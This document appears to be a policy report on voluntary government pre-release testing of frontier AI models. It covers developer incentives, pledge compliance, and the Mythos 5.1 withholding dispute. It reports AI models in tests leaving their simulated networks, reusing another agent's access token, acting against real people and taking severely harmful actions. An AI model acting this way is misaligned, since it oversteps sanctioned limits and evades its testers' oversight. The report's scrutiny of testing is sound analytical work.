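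The American government could close part of this gap by making a test the condition of an export licence. The Commerce Department would require a licence for models above some level of hacking ability and grant it once CAISI had had its three weeks to test the model. Trump's June order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models and doesn't limit the export laws. A developer that sold only to Americans could still skip the test, but testing would in practice become mandatory for a company with customers around the world.

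## Why developers take part or leave

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their American testing agreements since 2024, so presumably they expect to gain more than they lose. Because no developer is known to have withdrawn, much of the evidence about leaving comes from other AI pledges that companies later weakened or ignored.

### What a developer gains

The best-documented gain for developers who take part is skilled help with security, as OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT Agent show. But a developer can also hire private testers. In a company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, Meta listed eight outside organisations that had helped test its Muse Spark model. They included specialists in hacking and biosecurity, but no government body. CAISI and AISI can add classified knowledge to what private testers offer.

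The evidence on whether testing helps developers win business is mostly prediction. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* quotes Lisa Falzone, president of the security company Athena Security, who thinks a federal review could become a "meaningful trust signal in procurement". The article also cites FedRAMP and SOC 2, security schemes that were not mandatory at first but now influence which technology organisations buy. Testing does not guarantee government business, since Anthropic lost its Pentagon work while cooperating with both institutes.

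Outside testing improves a developer's standing with people who grade AI companies. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the 2026 index, partly because of its work with outside testers, although its grade was only a C+. It's much less clear whether ordinary customers notice the testing.

Developers that cooperate also get a say in the rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for example, reviewed a draft of the White House framework, though outsiders can't tell what they changed.

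Legal protection is the least tested benefit of taking part. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) argues that a company that follows its industry's common practices can cite this as evidence that it was not wilfully negligent, even if its own record is poor. A developer sued over a hacking incident could cite a CAISI test in the same way.

### What a developer pays

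Delay is probably the largest drawback of testing for developers. TechTarget notes that they plan launches months ahead around customers and competitors. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that their longest outside test before a release had lasted between two and three weeks. A test need not delay the launch by its full length, because the developer can finish the product while the testers work. OpenAI reported that outsiders completed their tests only after it had deployed the model widely inside the company.

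Staff time is harder to price. OpenAI gives outside testers free use of its models, and Google DeepMind pays its testers. OpenAI says it has no financial ties to CAISI or AISI, so its main expense in working with them is its own engineers' time. A company with thousands of employees can spare a few for testing, but a start-up may struggle to.

A developer also risks leaks of its plans or technology, and the June 2026 order requires safeguards against this. Testers usually access a model on the developer's own computers, so they don't hold a copy that someone could steal. They can still learn what the model does and roughly when it will launch, which could help a competitor.

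Testing has already produced findings that are awkward for developers. OpenAI published an account of an AISI hacking test in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol left the simulated network it was supposed to attack. The model took two unsanctioned actions, one of which was to reuse an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. OpenAI had to explain this behaviour even though AISI said a possible cause was that it had not told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet.

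Developers limit the embarrassment testing can cause by controlling publication. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release results are confidential unless it approves their publication, and that it has the final say over its own safety reports. METR, a nonprofit that tests models, published after OpenAI's review and said the company's changes had not affected its conclusions. Some findings by CAISI and AISI stay private, which OpenAI attributes to the testers' preference. These terms make testing easier for developers to accept but leave the public with less information.

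A bad result can also trigger the developer's own safety rules. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which originally required the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. He later wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, 2026, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. An outside tester would make it harder for any company to make such judgements.

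### Two developers and a 30-day test

Suppose two developers are each about to launch a model, and a government institute asks both for 30 days of testing. The figures here are invented. The gains described above are worth $150 million to each developer that takes part. The delay costs a developer $60 million if its rival also tests, because customers can't switch to the rival's new model in the meantime, and $300 million if the rival launches at once and takes customers. Leaving is worth $0.

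| | Rival takes part | Rival leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes part | 150 − 60 = **+90** | 150 − 300 = **−150** |
| Developer leaves | **0** | **0** |

A developer that expects its rival to take part should do the same, since 90 is better than 0. If it expects the rival to leave, it should leave too, since 0 is better than −150. Both taking part and both leaving are therefore stable outcomes, because neither developer gains by changing its choice alone, even though both would be better off if they both took part.

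With these numbers, a developer that is unsure about its rival should take part only if it thinks the rival is more than 62.5% likely to test. At exactly 62.5%, the expected gain (0.625 × 90) equals the expected loss (0.375 × 150). A rumour that the rival plans to skip its test could be enough to end cooperation, while a public record of who submitted which model would help to preserve it.

A penalty of 160 for leaving makes leaving worth −160, so taking part is better whether the rival tests (+90) or not (−150). Any penalty above 150 has this effect, and if it works, it never has to be imposed. A smaller penalty can still help. With a penalty of 60, taking part is better if the chance that the rival will test is above 37.5%.

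The biggest omission is that a developer can take part without allowing a full test. Suppose it hands over the model two days before launch and still gets 120 of the 150, because it can truthfully announce that a government tested its model. If the 300 loss builds up evenly over 30 days, two days account for at most 20 of it, so the developer keeps at least 100 whatever its rival does, which is more than it would get from leaving or from a full test. A penalty for leaving wouldn't apply to this developer. The penalty would have to depend on how long testers had the model and which version they got. This may be why there are recorded cases of late access but none of withdrawal.

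The example also leaves out the benefit to the public. A test that prevents a biological attack is worth far more to everyone else than to either company. Real developers differ in size. They also launch many models, so a developer that skips a test today may expect its rivals to skip theirs next time. Some competitors are in China, where an American penalty might not reach them.

Developers do seem to reason about rivals this way. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of pausing frontier development, but only if other well-resourced developers, including those in China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. A pause would be a much bigger sacrifice than a month of testing, so these positions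 are only indirect evidence of how developers think about testing.

### Why a credible law helps

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem since the 1990s. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements in which a polluter cooperates because the government might otherwise legislate. In their model, a company accepts a voluntary agreement if its cost is lower than the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the law will pass.

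Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argued that an industry can head off a law by cleaning up just enough that campaigning for further improvement isn't worth the time and money. They tested this on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of a law. Companies cut their releases more where membership grew. Membership is an imperfect measure, though, because members may also put pressure on companies directly, as customers or neighbours.

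In the two-developer example, the threat of a testing law has to be large to change the decision. Suppose the law would cost each developer 400, and one developer's departure would raise the chance of it passing by ten percentage points. The expected penalty is 40, far below the 150 needed. The departure would have to raise the chance by more than 37.5 points, and few single decisions to skip a test could do that.

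A law would also apply to every developer, including those that had cooperated, which creates a free-rider problem. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate it with two identical polluters. The regulator wants total emissions cut from 20 units to 16 and will tax both firms if they fail. If they share the cut, each earns $96. If one makes the whole cut, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. If neither acts, the tax leaves each with $64.

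Each firm would rather let the other make the cut, but would make it alone to avoid the tax. In the stable outcome, one firm volunteers and the other free rides. This meets the target but costs more in total than sharing the cut would. With a tougher target of 12 units, a lone volunteer earns $36, the same as under the tax, so it gains nothing by volunteering and the agreement may collapse.

Testing Anthropic's model doesn't make an untested Google model any safer, whereas one factory's pollution cuts can make up for another's emissions. But a developer that skips testing can still free ride politically. If Congress is satisfied when most leading developers cooperate, the remaining one avoids a law requiring tests without giving up any time before launch.

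A developer that doesn't take part can also share the good name of those that do, if outsiders can't tell them apart. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes how one company's failure can hurt a whole industry, and cites a finding that one manufacturer's drug recall lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by about 1%. In the American chemical industry, Barnett and King found that accidents did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up its Responsible Care code. OpenAI's limited launch after the Anthropic shutdown suggests that AI developers have a similar problem.

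Careful companies have a reason to want everyone in an industry code when they all share a reputation, but careless companies can then benefit by joining and doing little. Lenox reports that dirtier firms tended to join Responsible Care, which expelled no one for breaking the rules in its first decade. A testing agreement has the same weakness when outsiders can't see how much access each developer gives.

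A voluntary industry code can survive free riders. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* followed chemical companies for ten years and found evidence that members stayed mainly to preserve a useful institution, rather than for benefits that only members received. A few large developers might support testing for the same reason, since an accident at any one of them could lead to restrictions on them all.

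Successful voluntary schemes can also weaken the threat of regulation that supports them. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials became less keen on strict environmental rules when companies adopted fairly modest programmes of their own. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Members of Congress have continued to propose new bills since the White House accord of September 2026, but none of the main ones has passed.

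### The White House pledges of 2023

The Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated content, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and work on society's greatest challenges.

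Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Scores varied even more between the parts of the pledge:

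| Part of the pledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | 92% |
| Sharing information with other companies | 56% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |
| Sharing information with governments | 13% |

The top figure overstates how well the industry did, because a company that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling. The low figure for the security of model weights may be too low. Eleven companies scored zero, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for public evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. The scores therefore measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did.

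The figure for governments is more relevant to testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit, for their agreements with the American institute. By May 2026, Google and Microsoft had agreements too, making four of the 16 companies. Several of the other 12 don't make frontier models, so the share among frontier developers is higher, but reaching four took almost three years.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may encourage companies to keep their promises. But it is at least as likely that the members, which include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, scored higher because they had more staff to write reports and because the pledges suited their businesses better.

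### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four others joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each would publish a safety framework setting the thresholds above which it considered risks intolerable. Freshfields, a law firm, says the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They were to publish details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the pledges but said formal regulation would need to back them.

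The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found after the French summit that most of the original signers, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Compliance had improved by December 2025, when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 of the 20 companies as having published a framework. Six had published none, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

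Publishing a safety framework does not ensure that a developer will follow it. When xAI released its full framework in August 2025, six months late, it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking but did not apply all the safeguards that its framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the launch.

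In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with what it promised in Seoul. It had also written a separate, much less detailed framework to satisfy California's SB 53, so the law didn't cover its more detailed promises.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges, and that some companies had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Seven of the nine companies it graded had signed in Seoul. More than a year after the deadline, Mistral and China's Z.ai had not published a framework.

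Companies have kept their voluntary promises best when they only had to write a document, and worst when keeping them might have stopped a launch. Pre-deployment testing falls between the two. A developer is likely to sign an agreement and hand over models when the test fits its schedule, and to look for a way to avoid testing when it doesn't.

### Stock listings, lawsuits and insurance

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. If a developer's prospectus mentions government testing as a safeguard, quietly skipping a test becomes riskier. But being listed doesn't seem to make much difference by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic signed American testing agreements while privately owned, almost two years before Google and Microsoft, which had both been listed for many years. Meta, also listed, is not among the five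 developers in the American announcements. Having public shareholders may even make delay more expensive, since a missed launch date can lower the share price.

The Future of Life Institute describes a sharp rise in wrongful-death claims against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged people to harm themselves. CAISI's tests focus on other dangers, so they would do little to help developers defend those cases. They would be more relevant to the class action OpenAI faces over the Hugging Face breach.

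In a lawsuit, a pre-deployment test could help either side. A clean result suggests that the developer took care, while a report warning of the flaw that later caused the damage would be excellent evidence for the plaintiffs. Some lawyers might therefore advise a company not to ask for a test, though that advice looks worse if testing becomes the accepted standard of care.

The earlier example shows roughly how large the legal risk would have to be to change a developer's decision. Suppose a major hacking incident would cost a developer $5 billion in damages, and a full test lowers the chance of one from 5% to 3%. The test then saves an expected $100 million. If its rival doesn't test, the developer now loses $50 million by testing instead of $150 million. It would still leave if it expected its rival to, unless the test cut the risk by more than three percentage points.

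Insurance could make that uncertain saving show up regularly in a developer's premiums. An insurer might charge more to cover an untested model or refuse to cover it, so the developer would face consequences long before any accident. But insurers need a record of past claims to set a fair price, and few large claims have involved frontier models. They would also need to see test results that developers now keep confidential. And an insurer might accept a private auditor's report, in which case insurance would encourage testing without giving developers any reason to return to CAISI or AISI.

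## What happened when models were withheld from government testers

No developer has publicly ended a testing agreement, but developers have released several models that AISI had not tested. In 2024 and 2025, the developers seem to have decided this themselves. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI, and the White House may already have influenced Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 at the start of that month. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited about three months for access to another Anthropic model.

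All of these cases involve European testers. CAISI publishes so little that a developer could withhold a model from it without the public finding out.

### OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2024

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety. That November a larger group of companies at the Bletchley summit endorsed government testing of new models. Nobody set a date, listed the models or defined what access meant.

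Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not yet let AISI test their models before release. According to its sources, OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI their forthcoming models, and Anthropic had launched its Claude 3 models in March without a pre-release test by AISI. However, AISI had tested Google DeepMind's most capable Gemini models before their full release, which would explain how AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, could write in February that pre-deployment testing had begun.

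The companies gave practical reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country. Company insiders also feared that if they gave Britain special access, other governments would demand the same.

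The companies complained mostly because they had not yet worked out how to be tested, so the episode was partly a slow start. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, about two months after Politico's report, and OpenAI did the same with o1 before the end of the year. The report embarrassed the companies, but the publicity may not have made much difference, because Anthropic was already discussing tests with AISI when it came out. Britain had no law it could use to force the companies to cooperate, and it imposed no penalty.

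### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025

Google made a more specific promise in the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which developers agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in assessing their models' risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later.

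In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt frontier development. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to disclose which government agencies had tested each model and when. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous safety checks, including by AISI.

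Google's statement did not settle the dispute because it gave no date for AISI's test. Google did not make Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available until June. If AISI had received the model in April, Google could truthfully have said that AISI tested it before its full release, and the parliamentarians that millions of people were already using it. Developers often release a model in stages, so an agreement on testing "before release" needs to specify which stage counts.

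The letter was the main known negative consequence for Google. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 and announced the same day that AISI had received early access. It signed a research memorandum with AISI the next month. The parliamentarians may have had some influence on this, though Google had worked with AISI longer than any other developer and might have disclosed the test anyway.

### Mythos 5.1

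The 2026 dispute began with a model that Anthropic released in two versions. Fable 5.1 was for general use, while Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences and was available only to approved users. The two versions have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
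| Same week | AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release |
| About 9 September | The Financial Times reports that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed it |
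| 12 October | Britain's AI minister says AISI will keep its early access |
| November | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic had no known obligation to submit every model to AISI, but AISI had good reason to expect this one. Ticong (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic said in 2025 it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. In April 2026 AISI published its test results for Mythos Preview, the first model in the series. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

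The Financial Times described Mythos 5.1 as the first major model kept from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If Politico was right, Anthropic had already done this with Claude 3. But by September 2026 AISI had been testing Anthropic's main models for more than two years, so losing access was a much bigger change than lacking it in early 2024.

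In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI was still working closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed to its test of Astra the week before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Privately, British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Semafor described the fear as a worry that Washington alone would review frontier models.

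### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic did not explain its decision. Early reports said that it "declined" to submit the model, which could mean that it chose freely or that it gave in to pressure from its own government. Lack of time is an unlikely reason, because the Financial Times reported that Anthropic gave access to comparable American organisations.

Anthropic's launch announcement suggests that the US government was involved in restricting access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the government to add domestic and international partners. Anthropic had been in a similar position with Mythos 5 since June, when export controls took that model offline. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) says that by July the administration was dictating which companies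 could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Before anyone reported a formal request, British officials suspected that the US government was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1, as *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) noted on 18 September.

Two facts count against this explanation. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same week, so the White House was not then stopping every American developer from working with AISI. Ticong also points out that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though it was also restricted to selected American organisations. A rule about who may use a model therefore doesn't have to apply to its testers.

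AISI's July testing incident is another possible explanation, though neither Anthropic nor the government cited it. After AISI disclosed that agents running Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had acted against real people, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and AISI paused its riskiest ones. Either pause would have been a reason to delay testing a stronger hacking model, but AISI still tested Astra.

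Butcher (2026) states as fact in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House ordered companies in September to stop sharing models with British officials, and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched the model on 1 September. Unless officials gave the order that morning, either they had approached Anthropic earlier or Butcher has merged two separate events.

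American pressure is still the most likely explanation. Anthropic was negotiating with Washington over which foreigners could use its Mythos models, and giving one to a foreign government without permission less than three months after the shutdown would have been risky. OpenAI had no such history. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Anthropic may have been cautious without being asked.

### The White House request

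On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

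Officials wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried in Deccan Chronicle. This is a reasonable concern when a model is very good at finding software flaws. If the model can break into a hospital's network, the government wants the hospital to fix the flaw before more people can use it. But AISI is a close ally's testing institute with ties to British intelligence, and its testers are much less likely to misuse a model than the public, who will soon be able to buy it.

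The White House was asking to go first, and officials did not say that AISI could never have the models. But a delay can have the same effect as a refusal. Suppose American officials take 25 days with a model that is due to launch on day 30. AISI gets five days, enough to run its quickest tests but not to check them properly. If the Americans take the full 30 days, AISI cannot test the model before release.

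A senior official told Politico that the request was not new, saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's test of Astra casts doubt on that claim, though it could still be true if American officials finished with Astra early enough for OpenAI to share it with AISI before the launch. Nobody has said that they did. The claim is harder to reconcile with the testing of Fable 5, whose safeguards AISI, American officials and private firms all attacked in the weeks before its June launch. If there was a standing policy, it probably dates from the summer of 2026 at the earliest, and officials did not apply it consistently.

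It is also unclear which models the request kept from AISI. Kelly reported that AISI would not get to test Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the companies had launched all three on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. By then AISI could use the public versions like any other customer, but it would have lost the chance to test the models before launch and, without the developers' help, access to versions with safeguards removed. Neither company confirmed whether AISI had tested the models before 22 September, so these three are much less certain cases of withholding than Mythos 5.1.

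Politico did not report that officials had threatened either company. After the June shutdown, they hardly needed to.

### How AISI regained access

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

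Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented to Reuters, so the reasons for the American reversal are unknown. The administration may have decided that AISI's skills were useful to it, or that the request didn't justify a quarrel with an ally. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met Trump at the United Nations on the day the companies launched their new models. The administration was also asking more of developers. Two days before the reversal, Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times noted.

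The reversal allowed the developers to share their models with AISI but did not require them to, so a developer can still skip a British test, as it could in August. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would get the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last, telling Bloomberg that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed."

Narayan's other announcements did little to reduce that reliance. He set up a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks, after two pilot projects used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. Using frontier AI this way is probably a good idea, but it makes the government more dependent on the companies whose models it wants to test. According to Butcher, The Telegraph also expected changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting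 AI-related breaches. Those rules cover operators of critical infrastructure and would not give AISI a right to test models.

AISI and Anthropic kept working together through the dispute. On 23 October each published its own investigation of the July incident, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains. In December AISI published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had launched the month before. In September The Next Web had proposed judging Mythos 5.1 by whether AISI got Anthropic's next frontier model before release. By that test, the reports about Opus 5.5 suggested a lasting policy of withholding models, but Mythos 5.2 suggests that the policy ended.

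### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

The EU waited longer to begin testing. The June export controls cut off the access Anthropic had just offered it, and availability of Mythos 5 stayed limited even after Commerce lifted the controls at the end of that month. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in early September, about three months after the model's launch. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

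The American government caused the first part of the delay. Responsibility for the remaining two months is less clear, because Anthropic needed to agree terms with ENISA and probably also needed Washington's approval. There is no sign that ENISA or the EU penalised the company.

The EU's legal powers don't seem to have sped up access. The Commission's AI Office holds those powers, not ENISA, and the Commission could not fine developers until 2 August. It might also struggle to demand access to a model that Anthropic offers only to American organisations. But Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's Irish subsidiary provides its general-purpose models in Europe. If the AI Office had grounds for an evaluation, it could probably demand access to Fable 5.1's underlying model and learn much of what a test of Mythos 5.1 would have shown. Anthropic might then need American permission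 to comply.

### What went untested

AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, and the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped its objection only 40 days after the launch. For Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, the gap was at most 19 days. These gaps were short, but a pre-deployment test is supposed to happen before anyone outside the company relies on the model, and a later test can't replace that.

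Other outsiders did examine Mythos 5.1. METR, a private tester, had access for ten business days, could see the model's reasoning, and concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. AISI had less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so METR got better access to Mythos 5.1 than AISI sometimes got when it was included in testing. Three security organisations attacked the safeguards on Fable 5.1. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

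None of this work replaces AISI's speciality, which is testing how well a model can hack when its safeguards are off. METR concentrated on AI research and the security organisations on safeguards. The hacking scores in Anthropic's document come from the company's own runs. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack on known flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic still placed the model in the lower of its two risk categories for hacking, but noted that it was getting closer to the higher one. An independent tester would have been most useful for checking that judgement.

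AISI could not have made up for this by testing the public version, Fable 5.1. When Fable 5.1's filters detect a request related to hacking, it usually passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. Testing through an ordinary account would have taught AISI a lot about the filters but very little about what Mythos 5.1 can do.

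AISI also had a reason to want to test this model, because its predecessor had misbehaved in AISI's own tests. According to Ticong, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulation, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI was well placed to check whether this improvement was real. Anthropic conceded that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught the recent cases of models leaving their test environments.

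The American government may have tested Mythos 5.1 thoroughly, but no government findings from before the model's release are public. The Financial Times didn't name the American organisations that got access.

The direct danger to Britain was probably small. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and the public version, Fable 5.1, had strong filters. The danger would have been much greater if Anthropic had let anyone download the same model, or if someone had found a reliable way past those filters before AISI could warn British organisations what to expect.

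### What it cost the developers

No developer in these cases is known to have paid a fine, lost a contract or had a launch delayed because it skipped a European test:

| Case | Who decided | Known cost to the developer | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, early 2024 | The developers | Bad publicity | Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI early access to later models in 2024 |
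| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 (date of AISI's test undisclosed) | Google | An open letter from 60 parliamentarians | AISI got early access to Gemini 3 |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic, probably under American pressure | Bad publicity | AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 (unconfirmed) | The companies, at the White House's request | None known | The White House dropped its request in October |
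| Mythos 5 and ENISA, June to September 2026 | The US government at first, then unclear | None known | ENISA got Mythos 5 but not, at that point, Mythos 5.1 |

Access to later models usually returned within a few months, which lends some support to voluntary testing, but the reasons differed. In 2024 the developers and AISI were still building a working relationship, while in 2026 a British minister had to persuade the American government. British officials had little to bargain with besides AISI's expertise and their relationship with Washington, and they never publicly criticised Anthropic. That restraint may have helped Narayan's negotiations. It also meant that Anthropic faced almost no consequences for going along with Washington, whereas defying it could have led to another shutdown for the company.

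The public learned of most of these cases from journalists or campaigners. Anthropic disclosed on launch day that only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but the Financial Times reported only about a week later that AISI had been left out. If AISI had published a list of the models it received and the dates, the public would have known this on 1 September, and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro would be settled.

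The Next Web collected reactions to the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more such decisions because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. McBride called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. The October reversal counts against McBride's prediction so far, but it has lasted only two months and Narayan has declined to call it permanent.

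Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law could have helped with Claude 3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the developers were free to share their models and would have had to do so before selling them in Britain. It would have helped less in September 2026. Parliament could have barred Fable 5.1 from the British market until AISI had tested its underlying model, but if the White House had still refused, British customers would have lost the product and AISI would still have been unable to test the model.

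## Voluntary codes in medicines and chemicals

Governments have tested unreleased AI models for only about three years, which is too short to show whether developers will keep cooperating when a test costs them a lot of money. Drug and chemical companies have had voluntary schemes for decades, and researchers and government auditors have measured what the companies did. Some of these schemes asked companies to test their products, as CAISI and AISI do. Others were codes of conduct, which provide better evidence about enforcement and what a company loses by breaking its commitments.

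### Testing medicines in children

Doctors often give children medicines that companies have tested only in adults. Between 1994 and 2003, American officials tried to change this by asking companies for data, then rewarding them for it, then issuing a rule, and finally getting a law from Congress.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first tried to improve drug labels for children in 1994, when it encouraged companies that already had enough data on children to apply for a new label. Companies without enough data only had to say so on the label, so they could comply without running any studies. Similarly, a developer can comply with California's SB 53 by reporting that no outsider tested its model. According to BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, the FDA later concluded that its approach had not substantively increased the number of drugs with adequate labels for children.

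In 1997 Congress gave drug companies an incentive to study their drugs in children. If a company completed the studies that the FDA requested, the agency would wait an extra six months before approving a competitor's version of the drug, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe* explains. The extension covered the whole product, including sales to adults, and a company received it even if the results were disappointing.

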